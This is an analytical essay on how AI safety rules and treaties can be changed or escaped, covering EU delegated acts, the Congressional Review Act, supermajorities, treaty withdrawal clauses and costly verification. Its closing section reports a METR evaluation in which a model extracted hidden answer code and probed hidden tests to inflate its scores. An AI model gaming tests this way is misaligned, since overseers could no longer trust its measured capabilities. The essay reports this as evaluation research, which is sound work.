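The EU treaties require a majority of all members of Parliament, which is 361 of 720, or 60% of the votes cast if only 600 members vote. The Council needs the stricter form of qualified majority because it is not voting on a Commission proposal. At least 20 of the 27 governments must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

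The Commission could raise the computing threshold, which would free some models from the extra duties. The change would take effect even if 19 governments objected and Parliament voted 350 to 250 against it. The same would be true if the Commission lowered the threshold. The large majorities required to block a change therefore protect the Commission's latest decision rather than the previous rule.

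This arrangement makes it easier to keep up with new evidence than ordinary EU legislation does, since supporters of a change don't have to win votes in both institutions. The European Commission describes the Act as easy and quick to adapt. But a delegated act can wait up to six months after adoption before entering into force, and Article 97 has no faster route for emergencies.

Parliament and the Council also have some control over the power itself. The Commission received most of it for five years from 1 August 2024 and must report on it at least nine months before that period ends. Unlike a power subject to an ordinary sunset clause, it continues for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the end.

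Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, with the same majority that it needs to object. However, revocation leaves existing delegated acts in force. If Parliament revoked the power because of a bad change, the Commission could no longer use it to correct that change, and the EU might have to pass a new law to do so.

Neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have blocked a delegated act under the AI Act. Under other EU laws, objections are rare but sometimes succeed. In 2016 Parliament voted 602 to 4 to reject rules on what firms must tell small investors about financial products. In 2019 the Council blocked a measure that favoured wifi over 5G for connecting cars. In 2022 an objection in Parliament to the Commission's plan to class some gas and nuclear projects as green investments failed, with 278 of the 353 votes it needed.

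In the 2022 case, 328 members voted against the objection, so it would have failed under simple majority voting too. These cases are too few to show how often the higher requirement changes the result, but they suggest that Parliament can act when almost everyone agrees a measure is bad, as the theory predicts. An AI rule that divides members along party lines would be much harder to stop.

### Congress and the president's veto

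Some of the legislative vetoes that the Supreme Court ended in *INS v. Chadha* let one chamber of Congress act alone. In 1975 the House of Representatives used such a power to reverse a decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student born in Kenya, stay in the United States.

The court ruled that the House had in effect made law, which requires both chambers to agree and the president to have a chance to veto. A statute therefore can't let 51 senators cancel an AI agency's rule on their own.

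The Congressional Review Act of 1996 works within that limit. Agencies must send their rules to Congress, which can pass a resolution of disapproval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026), the rule loses all force if both chambers approve the resolution and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. The Senate can pass the resolution by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.

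If the president supports the rule, the simple majority turns into two thirds of each chamber, because that is what it takes to override a veto. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* gives these figures up to 11 December 2025:

| President | Repeals signed | Resolutions vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 | 0 |
| Barack Obama | 0 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 16 | 1 |
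| Joe Biden | 3 | 11 |
| Donald Trump, second term | 22 | 0 |

Congress failed to override any of the 17 vetoes. The 42 repeals are a tiny share of the rules agencies issue. Between 1996 and March 2025, members introduced more than 500 resolutions and agencies made over 109,000 rules, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*.

Most of the repeals cancelled rules from a previous president's administration. Members of Congress have 60 working days after receiving a rule to introduce a resolution, so rules from the last months of a presidency are the most vulnerable to repeal. If an agency tightened its AI testing rule in response to an evidence shock just before a change of president, 51 senators and a House majority could remove it, however strong the evidence. Had the agency issued the rule a year earlier, a friendly president could have vetoed the repeal.

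When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have enough votes to pass resolutions against the Trump administration's rules. Brugger (2026), in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*, expected that such a majority might force Trump to use his veto. Democrats would need the votes of as many as 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every member voted.

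After a disapproval, the agency also can't issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorises it (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). If Congress had cancelled an AI containment rule in June 2026, the agency could not have restored it after the intrusion at Hugging Face in July without a new law, which would probably have needed 60 votes in the Senate. This restriction is poorly suited to AI safety, where evidence can change within weeks.

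### Who decides what a simple majority can reach

The Act defines the rules it covers broadly but excludes those that apply only to particular parties, so it would normally not cover a decision about one company's model. Congress could cancel the general testing standard but not a refusal of one company's model, much as New Zealand's ministers can change the central bank's objective but not set the interest rate.

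That boundary has proved weaker than it looks. The Environmental Protection Agency had granted California waivers to set stricter vehicle emission standards. Brugger reports that Congress's auditors and the Senate's procedural adviser both said the waivers were not rules under the Act. On 21 May 2025 the Senate voted to treat them as rules anyway, and the next day it voted to repeal them (dates from Ballotpedia, 2025). Trump signed the repeals in June.

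Republicans said they were reining in an overreaching administration. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, warned that Congress could now call any executive action a rule. *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against this use of the Act in September 2026, and calls the decision "an initial blow".

Congress can also reverse old decisions that an agency never sent to it, because the 60-day period for those decisions never began. An opinion from Congress's auditors that such a decision is a rule can start the period years later. In April 2026 both chambers voted to reverse a moratorium on mining in Minnesota that was more than three years old. An AI agency could protect itself by sending its guidance and policy statements to Congress at once, while the president who appointed its leaders is still in office.

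Other countries have had similar trouble making supermajority requirements binding. Britain passed a law in 2011 that generally required two thirds of the House of Commons to agree before an early election. In October 2019 the government fell short of two thirds, so it introduced a short bill that set an election date and needed only a simple majority. The opposition then changed its mind, and the bill passed by 438 votes to 20, which would have met the two-thirds requirement. But a government with a bare majority could have passed the same kind of bill.

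### A company's stockholders

Private bodies also use supermajorities. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose some of its directors. In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required percentages, which the account did not give, would rise as the trust gained power over more board seats.

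Anthropic made the requirement rise over time because it expected to have less need to experiment as it gained experience, while the stakes would be higher. This resembles Dal Bó's result that more stable conditions justify a higher threshold. But the evidence about AI has not become more stable since 2023, so the trust might be harder to change when change is most needed.

The requirement also protects trustees only if people who want to protect them hold enough voting stock. If the threshold were 80%, any group with slightly more than 20% of the votes could block changes to the trust, but investors with a strong interest in early releases could rewrite it if they held 85%. Each sale of new voting stock could change the balance, as elections do in a legislature, though the public has no vote.

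### Letting a minority decide

The obvious objection to all these arrangements is that a minority can keep a rule that most people want to change. On the nine-member board, three unelected members could block a change supported by their six colleagues, the government and most voters. A president and 34 senators can preserve an agency's rule that the rest of Congress wants to overturn. This is especially hard to defend if people are losing their jobs because of the rule and those blocking the change don't have to explain why.

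One reply is that a majority might choose the requirement for itself. In *Voting on Majority Rules*, Messner and Polborn (2004) modelled people voting on reforms that cost money now and bring benefits later. In the model, older people are more sceptical of such reforms because they have less time to enjoy the benefits and may pay more of the tax. These voters choose to require a supermajority for future reforms. Dal Bó likewise found that members voting by simple majority would adopt the supermajority that the median member prefers.

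That answer is good for today's voters but weaker for people who had no say. In a model with overlapping generations, some of the people who will live under the requirement were too young to vote on it. Voters also can't foresee every kind of evidence. Someone who agreed in 2026 that relaxing an AI rule should require a two-thirds vote might not have agreed if they had known what AI models would do in 2029.

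The case for a supermajority is stronger when a decision cannot be reversed. Messner and Polborn (2012) studied a project that voters can either approve permanently now or reconsider later, when they know more about how it affects them. Simple majority voting sets the same threshold for approving and rejecting the project, even though voters can revisit only a rejection.

Moldovanu and Rosar, in *Brexit Dynamic Voting with an Irreversible Option*, found that supermajority voting beats simple majority voting when a polarised electorate votes repeatedly on whether to take an irreversible step. But if the required supermajority is too small, voters may still take the step very quickly when they would do better never to take it. Requiring majorities in two consecutive votes avoids this problem without making the legislature guess the perfect threshold.

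A supermajority requirement can also fail to restrain the people it was meant for. In *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits*, Grüner (2017) considered governments that overspend for strategic reasons. Requiring a supermajority for a deficit can make voters better off, but may make them worse off when the current majority is large. A coalition with 70 of 100 seats can meet a two-thirds requirement alone, while a later government with 55 seats can't undo the coalition's decisions.

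The law could also vary the requirement with the size of the change. In *Flexible Majority Rules for Central Banks*, Gersbach and Pachl proposed that small changes in interest rates should need few votes, possibly fewer than half, and that large changes should need more. They measure the change over a set period, so members can't get around the requirement by making several small cuts. An AI board might need five votes to cut required testing from six months to five within a year, and eight to cut it to one month. But an evidence shock may justify a large change, which would then need nearly every member's vote.

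For AI, the requirement would probably work better if, like the hurdles for waivers, it depended on whether the board can reverse its decision. Five of the nine members could approve access that five could later withdraw. Publishing a model for download, which the board cannot undo, could require majorities in two votes, 90 days apart. In the invented case, an approval in March would need a second in June, giving the testers three more months to try to break the safeguards.

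## Escape and withdrawal clauses in international agreements

Requiring two votes can delay the publication of a dangerous model at home, but it doesn't stop a company abroad from publishing a similar one. Governments need an agreement with each other to address that. Nobody can reliably force a major power to keep to a treaty, so drafters have to plan for a member wanting to break it.

International agreements can offer countries two ways out of their obligations. An escape clause usually means a provision that lets a country suspend an obligation for a while and remain a member. A withdrawal clause lets it leave the agreement, which then no longer binds it.

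### Paying to break a rule

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that have agreed to keep their tariffs low. Each year, companies press their governments for protection, and neither government knows how strong that pressure will be the next year, at home or abroad. It might change because imports surge or a new technology wipes out jobs, for instance.

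In a trade agreement without an escape clause, each country can only threaten to end cooperation for good if the other cheats. That threat deters cheating until one government has a year so bad that raising tariffs is worth losing the agreement. An escape clause lets that government raise tariffs temporarily if it openly pays a penalty, and it goes back to cooperating afterwards. The other country doesn't retaliate, because it may want to use the clause itself one day.

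In the model, B is what a government would gain this year by raising tariffs, k is the penalty for using the escape clause, and K is the most the government would give up to preserve the agreement. If B and k are both greater than K, the government breaks the agreement. Otherwise, it follows the rule when B is less than k and uses the escape clause when B is at least k.

For example, suppose K is 10. (In the full model K itself depends on k, but a fixed value shows the logic.)

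| Penalty (k) | Ordinary year (B = 2) | Crisis (B = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the escape clause | Uses the escape clause |
| 5 | Keeps the rule | Uses the escape clause, then returns |
| 15 | Keeps the rule | Breaks the agreement |

With a penalty of 1, the agreement survives but compliance is low, while a penalty of 15 keeps both countries compliant until the first crisis, which ends the agreement. In Lohmann's model of central banks, too high a penalty for an override leaves the country stuck with the banker's mistakes. Treaty members can withdraw, so too high a penalty destroys the agreement.

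The penalty for using an escape clause needs no outside enforcer, because a country pays it to stay in the agreement. An international body only has to confirm the payment and tell the other members. But a government that cares little about the future, perhaps because it expects to lose the next election, will pay less.

Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Countries bargain less fiercely over terms they can later escape, and they set the penalty for using the clause before anyone knows who will need it first. This argument is less reassuring for AI because they model two identical countries, whereas a country that leads in AI and one that trails can already guess what will tempt each of them to use the clause.

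### What the WTO charges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an escape clause of this kind, called a safeguard. It works as follows:

1. A national authority investigates in public and must find that rising imports have caused, or threaten to cause, serious injury to a domestic industry.
2. The country notifies the other members and consults the exporting countries.
3. It may then restrict the imports for up to four years, or eight with an extension. It has to ease the restriction at regular intervals if it lasts more than a year.
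4. It tries to agree on compensation with the exporters, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If they can't agree within 30 days, the exporters may impose equivalent restrictions of their own.
5. The exporters must wait three years to do this if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules.

The three-year wait dates from 1994, when governments decided that the old compensation requirement was too strict. Under the earlier trade agreement, GATT, exporters could demand compensation from the start. Rosendorff and Milner report that countries used its escape clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. These are extra tariffs on goods that a foreign company sells unfairly cheaply, and they require no compensation. Governments also pressed exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily", a practice the 1994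 rules banned.

These numbers fit the theory, but there is another possible explanation. An antidumping duty can single out one country's exporters, whereas a safeguard normally applies to all exporting countries and so antagonizes more of them.

The free period can also reward a country that breaks the rules. In March 2002 the United States put safeguard tariffs on steel. WTO judges finally ruled against them in November 2003, and President Bush lifted them the next month, just before the EU was due to retaliate. American steelmakers got about 20 months of protection, and nobody had to compensate the exporters. If AI's task horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 32-fold in 20 months.

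*The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* argues that weaker flexibility mechanisms have since made it harder for the big trading countries to keep cooperating, citing the US block on appointing appeal judges and unilateral US tariffs. The model predicts such actions when the official way out becomes too difficult, although the United States had other reasons for both.

### Do countries promise more if they can escape?

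If escape clauses help cooperation, the countries best able to use them should make bigger promises. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested this in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* using antidumping duties. A country needs its own antidumping law to impose these duties, so some countries can use this escape clause more easily than others.

A country about to join the WTO has a reason to pass an antidumping law, so simply comparing countries with and without one would mislead. Kucik and Reinhardt found that joining countries do tend to adopt such laws, and therefore modelled the choice to adopt one together with the choices it might influence. After this correction, countries with an antidumping law were significantly more likely to join the WTO and accepted tighter limits on their tariffs. They also charged lower tariffs in practice, even though they could have used their extra freedom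 to charge more.

Statistical corrections cannot fully rule out the possibility that pro-trade governments do all these things for some other reason. The study is still the best evidence that letting countries escape their obligations can increase commitment, at least where they can reverse what they do while exempt.

Human rights treaties have an escape clause that requires no compensation. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may suspend (or "derogate from") some rights during an officially declared emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It must tell the other members which rights it is suspending and why. It may never suspend certain rights, such as freedom from torture.

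Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, compiled global data on derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007. They argue that governments derogate to gain time from voters, courts and interest groups, while signalling that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. This would explain their finding that democracies are the most likely to derogate. A dictator who fears neither judges nor voters gains little from a formal notice and can detain people without one.

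If an AI treaty had an escape clause, the countries that filed notices under it might be the least worrying ones. But *Pandemic Pass?* found that derogations during COVID-19 did not fit this pattern.

### Leaving for good

Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, cites a random sample of 142 treaties in which 60% had a withdrawal clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. The usual clause requires six or twelve months' notice but doesn't require a country to give reasons. Helfer explains that drafters face a dilemma because an easy exit persuades more countries to join and to accept deeper commitments, but members then invest less in a treaty that others may abandon.

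Major arms control treaties typically allow a member to withdraw only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Because the withdrawing country makes that judgement itself, the condition prevents very few withdrawals.

| Treaty | Notice | Who left | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 3 months | North Korea, 2003 | It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 |
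| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2002 | It began building missile defence silos in Alaska two days later |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2019 | It tested a missile of a banned type 16 days later |
| Ottawa Convention on landmines | 6 months, but longer if the country is at war | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which gave notice in 2025 | The last withdrawal took effect in February 2026 |

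North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 but suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it claimed that it had only that one day left to serve, and left. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, but the country kept its weapons.

The United States followed the INF Treaty's withdrawal timetable, but this did little for Russia. It gave notice in February 2019, citing a Russian missile that it said violated the treaty, and immediately suspended its own obligations. The Pentagon began making parts for a new missile in March, so it had one ready to test soon after the notice period ended in August.

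A withdrawal from the landmine convention can't take effect while the departing country is at war, which is when a country most wants to leave. The five countries that withdrew all border Russia and were at peace. Ukraine was at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention has no clause that allows suspension, and several members objected.

Rosendorff and Milner noticed that arms control treaties often allow withdrawal but not temporary escape. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control than in trade. But surprises can also come from abroad, and governments without an escape clause have improvised one. Russia did so in 2023 by suspending New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. International law lets a country suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, so each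 government tends to accuse the other of one.

A notice period can also give a country time to change its mind. The first US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took effect in November 2020, a day after the presidential election. The winner rejoined within months. (His successor gave notice again in January 2025.)

### A treaty that takes the leaver's chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, has drafted the most detailed AI treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the text, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and some kinds of AI research. The treaty would also move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's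 H100 chips into a monitored facility.

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration and copies the "extraordinary events" wording from arms control. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that year it has to:

- cooperate with inspectors, who must be able to certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves
- remove its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them

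A country that withdraws remains subject to what the draft calls protective actions. If members have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, they may respond with sabotage, seizure of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues say they found no historical withdrawal clause that goes this far.

An earlier version of *Article XV* had the same notice period and the same duty to give up chips, but a new international agency supervised the withdrawal. The later text gives a larger role to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary*, published in 2026, explains that the Council acts by unanimous consent. If China wanted to leave, its chips would have to go somewhere the Council approved, and China could veto every proposal unless it lost its seat during the notice period. The draft works much better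 against a smaller country, which has no seat.

Smaller countries have less say over changes too. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees. Other members can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. If the Council tightened the rules in a way that ruined Britain's AI industry, Britain could leave only by giving up the chips that industry needs.

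The draft is more flexible about technical details. A technical body can update most definitions, including the computing thresholds, unless a Council member vetoes the change. In an emergency, its director can also change key thresholds for up to 30 days, after which the change needs the Council's approval. A threshold could therefore change within days of an evidence shock, which none of the arms control treaties in the table allows.

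Scher and colleagues think requiring consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure. This works if only one of the two countries wants to relax them, but if both face a recession and want the growth that better AI might bring, nobody on the Council has a reason to object.

### Five years to agree on new terms

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight earlier agreements and found that none specified the conditions under which it would end because it had done its job. They dealt mainly with members that wanted to leave early. (His survey gives the NPT six months' notice, but its Article X requires only three.)

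Finke assumes a limit on the computing power that members may use to train a model, and recommends this timetable:

1. The limit applies from the start, and the members set up a new organisation.
2. Over the next five years, the organisation proposes conditions for raising the limit. These must address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.
3. If the members can't agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
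4. Meanwhile, a member may leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke's reason for waiting is that nobody can yet say what would make further development safe. He borrows the approach from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they knew what measures to take. Unlike that treaty, which imposed no binding cuts at first, his agreement would impose its limit immediately because AI develops so much faster.

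Step 3 is the weak point because the two-year extension needs agreement, so a member that wants the limit gone can refuse every proposal and wait. Finke himself warns that developers who expect a fixed limit to lapse would spend the last months preparing to expand. Making the extension automatic unless the members vote to end it would remove the reward for stalling, at least until the extension ran out.

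He chose four months' notice in case a country that never signed acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members need to be free to respond within that time. He thinks the agreement should have no withdrawal clause if no outsider has a realistic chance of catching up.

He bases that partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. But that treaty let members end it from 1936 with two years' notice, and it expired on schedule after Japan gave notice in December 1934. It is better evidence for a long period in which nobody may leave, followed by a slow exit, than for having no exit.

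### What a notice period protects

MIRI's 12-month notice period would give the remaining members more time than Finke's four months. How much that helps depends on what the leaving country does in the meantime. The table assumes that the country needs three months to prepare its data centres and six to train a model above the limit, and it counts the months from giving notice to having the model.

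| What the leaving country does | 4 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the notice to end before doing anything | 13 | 21 |
| Prepares during the notice period, but doesn't train | 10 | 18 |
| Prepares and trains in secret from the first day | 9 | 9 |

A longer notice period delays only a country that obeys the limit while it waits. If the country cheats, its rivals may be worse off than with no notice period, because the treaty still binds them. With 12 months' notice, the cheating country would have its model three months before anyone else could lawfully start work. That matters a lot when the leaders are close together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Finke puts the gap between the two countries at about seven months.

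The notice period mostly gives members time for inspection and negotiation. To protect the remaining members, the treaty has to let inspectors stay until the last day of that period and let members suspend their own obligations as soon as someone catches the departing member cheating. It also has to address what the departing member owns when it leaves.

MIRI's duty to give up chips addresses this, since a country without chips would take much longer than nine months. But a government that withdrew to build superintelligence would have to surrender the means to build it, so it has no reason to use the withdrawal clause. It would do better to stay in and cheat, or to leave without cooperating and dare the others to attack. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, the penalty for an orderly exit is above K.

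Scher and colleagues acknowledge that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create, but mention some that don't depend on the cooperation of the country leaving. For example, all new AI chips could contain locks that need regular approval from several countries, so the others could disable a departing country's chips by refusing to renew approval. This could serve most of the purpose of the notice period. But each country would also give its rivals the power to shut down computers that its hospitals and banks may rely on, and might worry that they would use that power in an unrelated dispute.

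A milder approach would follow the model of investment treaties. Helfer notes that many of them protect existing investments for another 10, 15 or 20 years after a country leaves. An AI treaty could likewise let inspectors stay for several years after a country withdraws, at any data centre built while it was a member. The departing country would keep its chips, and the remaining members would have a good chance of noticing a banned training run.

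### Will countries join what they can't leave?

The obvious objection to these barriers is that no major power would sign a treaty that contained them. A government that is unsure how dangerous AI is, or whether its rivals will comply, will want to know that it can leave. Finke adds that members are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom.

MIRI argues that its agreement could work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could hold back countries outside it. A small country might then prefer to join and keep its access to AI. But this incentive can't bring in the United States or China, because the coalition couldn't exist without both of them.

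Countries will sometimes sign a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Nearly every country has signed the UN Charter, which has none. Members of such a treaty may still be able to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may withdraw if the parties meant to allow it or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. It can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. That argument would be awkward for a member of an AI treaty, because the parties would have made the treaty mainly because they expected rapid change.

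The NPT offers a compromise. In the 1960s West Germany and Italy, among others, didn't want to give up nuclear weapons forever, so the treaty ran for 25 years, after which a conference had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the members made it permanent. Countries that would not have promised so much at the start agreed to it after seeing how the treaty worked. A similar trial period for AI would need to be shorter, and Finke's five years seems reasonable.

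A temporary escape clause might also make countries more willing to join, but copying the WTO's would be a mistake. When one country restricts steel imports, its trading partners can respond by restricting trade of equal value. If one country trained a forbidden model and the others could each train one in response, the danger would multiply. The models would also still exist after the escape period ended, unlike a tariff that a government has lifted.

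A member using the escape clause would have to accept some other burden. For example, a member that wanted to exceed the training limit to do medical research could train the model in another member's data centre, with inspectors present, and leave it there under joint control. Few governments would accept those terms for a project they could do without, but one with an urgent need might still prefer them to leaving the agreement.

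## Deciding when the evidence has changed

A country that asks to exceed a treaty's training limit for urgent medical research may need the model, or may be looking for a way around the limit. The other members can't tell which if only that country has seen the evidence. Every escape clause raises this problem, because someone has to establish that its trigger has occurred.

In the invented case, suppose the minister says that secret intelligence reports show the company's new safeguards stopping real attackers. A minister with such reports would ask for the release, but so would one who had none and only wanted to win an election. In Lohmann's model both sides see the same shock, so neither can bluff about it. Other economists have studied what happens when only one side sees it.

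### Freedom up to a limit

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who decides today how much freedom to have next year. By then the person will know more about their needs, but will also be tempted to spend too much. If outsiders could verify those needs, a contract could allow extra spending exactly when it is needed. If only the person knows them, the person can only remove some options in advance.

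A law can sometimes prevent unjustified cuts to testing, without anyone having to check the evidence, by removing the options in the middle. Suppose the law requires a year of testing, and the evidence justifies either no cut or a five-month cut. The minister always wants to cut two months more than the evidence justifies. If the law allows only those two choices, then when the evidence justifies no cut, he leaves the rule alone, because the two-month cut he wants is closer to zero than to five. This stops working if he wants to cut over two and a half months more than the evidence justifies, or if the evidence can justify a cut of any size.

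Amador and colleagues found that when needs can be of any size, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition on how the needs are distributed, that minimum is the only rule, and the person may otherwise spend freely. The same reasoning supports a spending cap for governments that value public spending more than citizens do.

In AI safety law, the equivalent would be a limit on how far a minister may cut the testing period. Suppose the justified cut is equally likely to be anything from zero to six months, and the harm from a mistake is the square of its size in months.

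| Temptation | Best limit on the cut | Average loss with that limit | Average loss with no limit | Average loss if the cut is always 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 months | 0.78 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 months | 4 months | 2.22 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 | 9 | 3 |

With a two-month temptation, a minister who takes the full four-month cut has evidence for a cut of between two and six months. That range averages four, so the limit is right on average when the minister reaches it. With a three-month temptation, the minister takes the maximum whatever the evidence, so the freedom to choose a smaller cut has no value.

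*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) reaches a similar result for a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does. For a broad class of economies, the best rule is a cap on inflation, set lower when the bank is more tempted to stimulate the economy. A 2004 version of the paper adds that a bank with no special knowledge should have no discretion. A minister who has heard only the company's account of its safeguards is in much the same position as that bank.

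The cap may need to change over time. In *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model*, Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2017) let prices depend on the inflation people expect later. The best rule in their model has a floor as well as a ceiling, and both move with what the central bank promised in the previous period. Companies also plan around what a safety board announces, so a board might deserve less room to depart from a rule soon after promising to keep it.

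*Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) shows that making people give something up for nobody's benefit can sometimes improve an arrangement, even when there are only two possible levels of need. This corrects Amador and colleagues, who had concluded that the best arrangement never includes such waste in that case. A tedious procedure for using an escape clause could therefore be worth having even if it produces no information, provided that people with a real need are more willing to put up with it.

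None of this works well when the evidence changes suddenly, because a fixed limit is most restrictive when the change is largest. Athey and colleagues say they are not discussing opt-outs for rare events, which "everyone agrees" are necessary.

### Paying for a check

*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) models a rule-writer who can pay to check how much a better-informed party needs. If the cost of checking is low enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The better-informed party can do anything up to the limit. To go further, it has to request a check, and if the check confirms a large enough need, it gets exactly what the evidence justifies.

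Suppose the minister's temptation is two months and a check does 2.25 units of harm, as much as an error of 1.5 months. The best rule of this kind lets the minister cut up to 1.5 months freely and grants an exception only when the evidence justifies cutting more than three months.

| Cut the evidence justifies | Cut the minister wants | What happens | Loss | Loss with a plain four-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
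| 0.5 months | 2.5 months | The minister takes 1.5 months without a check | 1 | 4 |
| 2.5 months | 4.5 months | The minister takes 1.5 months, because a check would cost more than it saved | 1 | 2.25 |
| 5 months | 7 months | A check confirms the need, and the minister gets 5 months | 2.25 | 1 |

Averaged over all possible cuts, the loss is 1.5 with the escape clause and 2.22 with the plain limit. The escape clause does slightly worse in the last row, once the check is counted in the loss. It does better in ordinary cases because a legislature that has another route for large needs can reduce the minister's free allowance from four months to one and a half. Halac and Yared likewise explain that checking the largest claims disciplines people with smaller ones, who can no longer pass them off as large.

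If the cost of a check falls to 1, the average loss drops to 0.78. If it rises to 4, the escape clause is no better than the plain limit. This supports Winter and Bullock's argument for building government expertise early, because a government with its own trained testers and secure facilities can check a claim more cheaply.

In the middle row, the minister would rather have 2.5 months than 1.5, so he has a reason to request a check even though his need is too small under the rule. The law has to discourage this, for example by taking away the 1.5 months he gets without a check if the check fails. The legislature also has to refuse him 2.5 months even after it has paid for a check that shows he deserved them. If it always granted whatever the check supported, ministers would request checks in three quarters of cases, and the average loss would rise to 1.88.

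An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016), shows that when checks are more expensive, it may be best to check only middle-sized claims and let the largest through unchecked, which saves money. But whoever wrote the rule must then tolerate excesses that they would want to stop at the time. If they can't commit to that, a limit with an escape clause is the best rule whenever checking is worthwhile. Legislatures are unlikely to promise to approve the biggest cuts in AI testing without checking them, so the limit with an escape clause is probably the relevant rule.

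Halac and Yared also describe how Germany tightened the trigger in its fiscal rule. Until 2010 the government could exceed its deficit limit because of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could mean almost anything. The newer wording requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control that seriously affects its finances. Parliament must approve both the exception and a repayment plan.

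### Three kinds of trigger

An AI law could use a fixed number, a measured capability or the judgement of experts.

| Trigger | Example | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | A company used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model | Anyone with the training records | The number may stop tracking the danger |
| Measured capability | The model completes half of all tasks that take a person a working week | Testers with access to the model | The result depends on how they run and score the test |
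| Expert judgement | A panel concludes that the safeguards would stop most attackers | Other experts, if the panel publishes its reasons | People can stretch vague words to fit the answer they want |

A fixed threshold for training compute is the easiest standard to check, and officials can apply it before the company has finished training. However, it doesn't measure what the model can do. Suppose that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. It would be just as dangerous but fall far below the threshold.

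Experts can respond to a danger that the law's drafters didn't foresee. They may also suspect something they can't yet prove, and a law that accepts only proof would silence them. *The Limits of Verifiability* finds that tying people's claims to their evidence improves communication when their interests differ enough from the listener's, but hinders it when their interests are close. So it makes sense to demand proof from a company seeking a release, while letting the board's own testers raise a well-explained concern without it.

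Measured capability concerns the danger itself and produces a number, which makes it look like the natural compromise. However, recent tests show that the number can depend on a lot of judgement that isn't visible in the result.

### One model, three answers

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its attempt to measure the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

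| How METR treats cheating | Estimated task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

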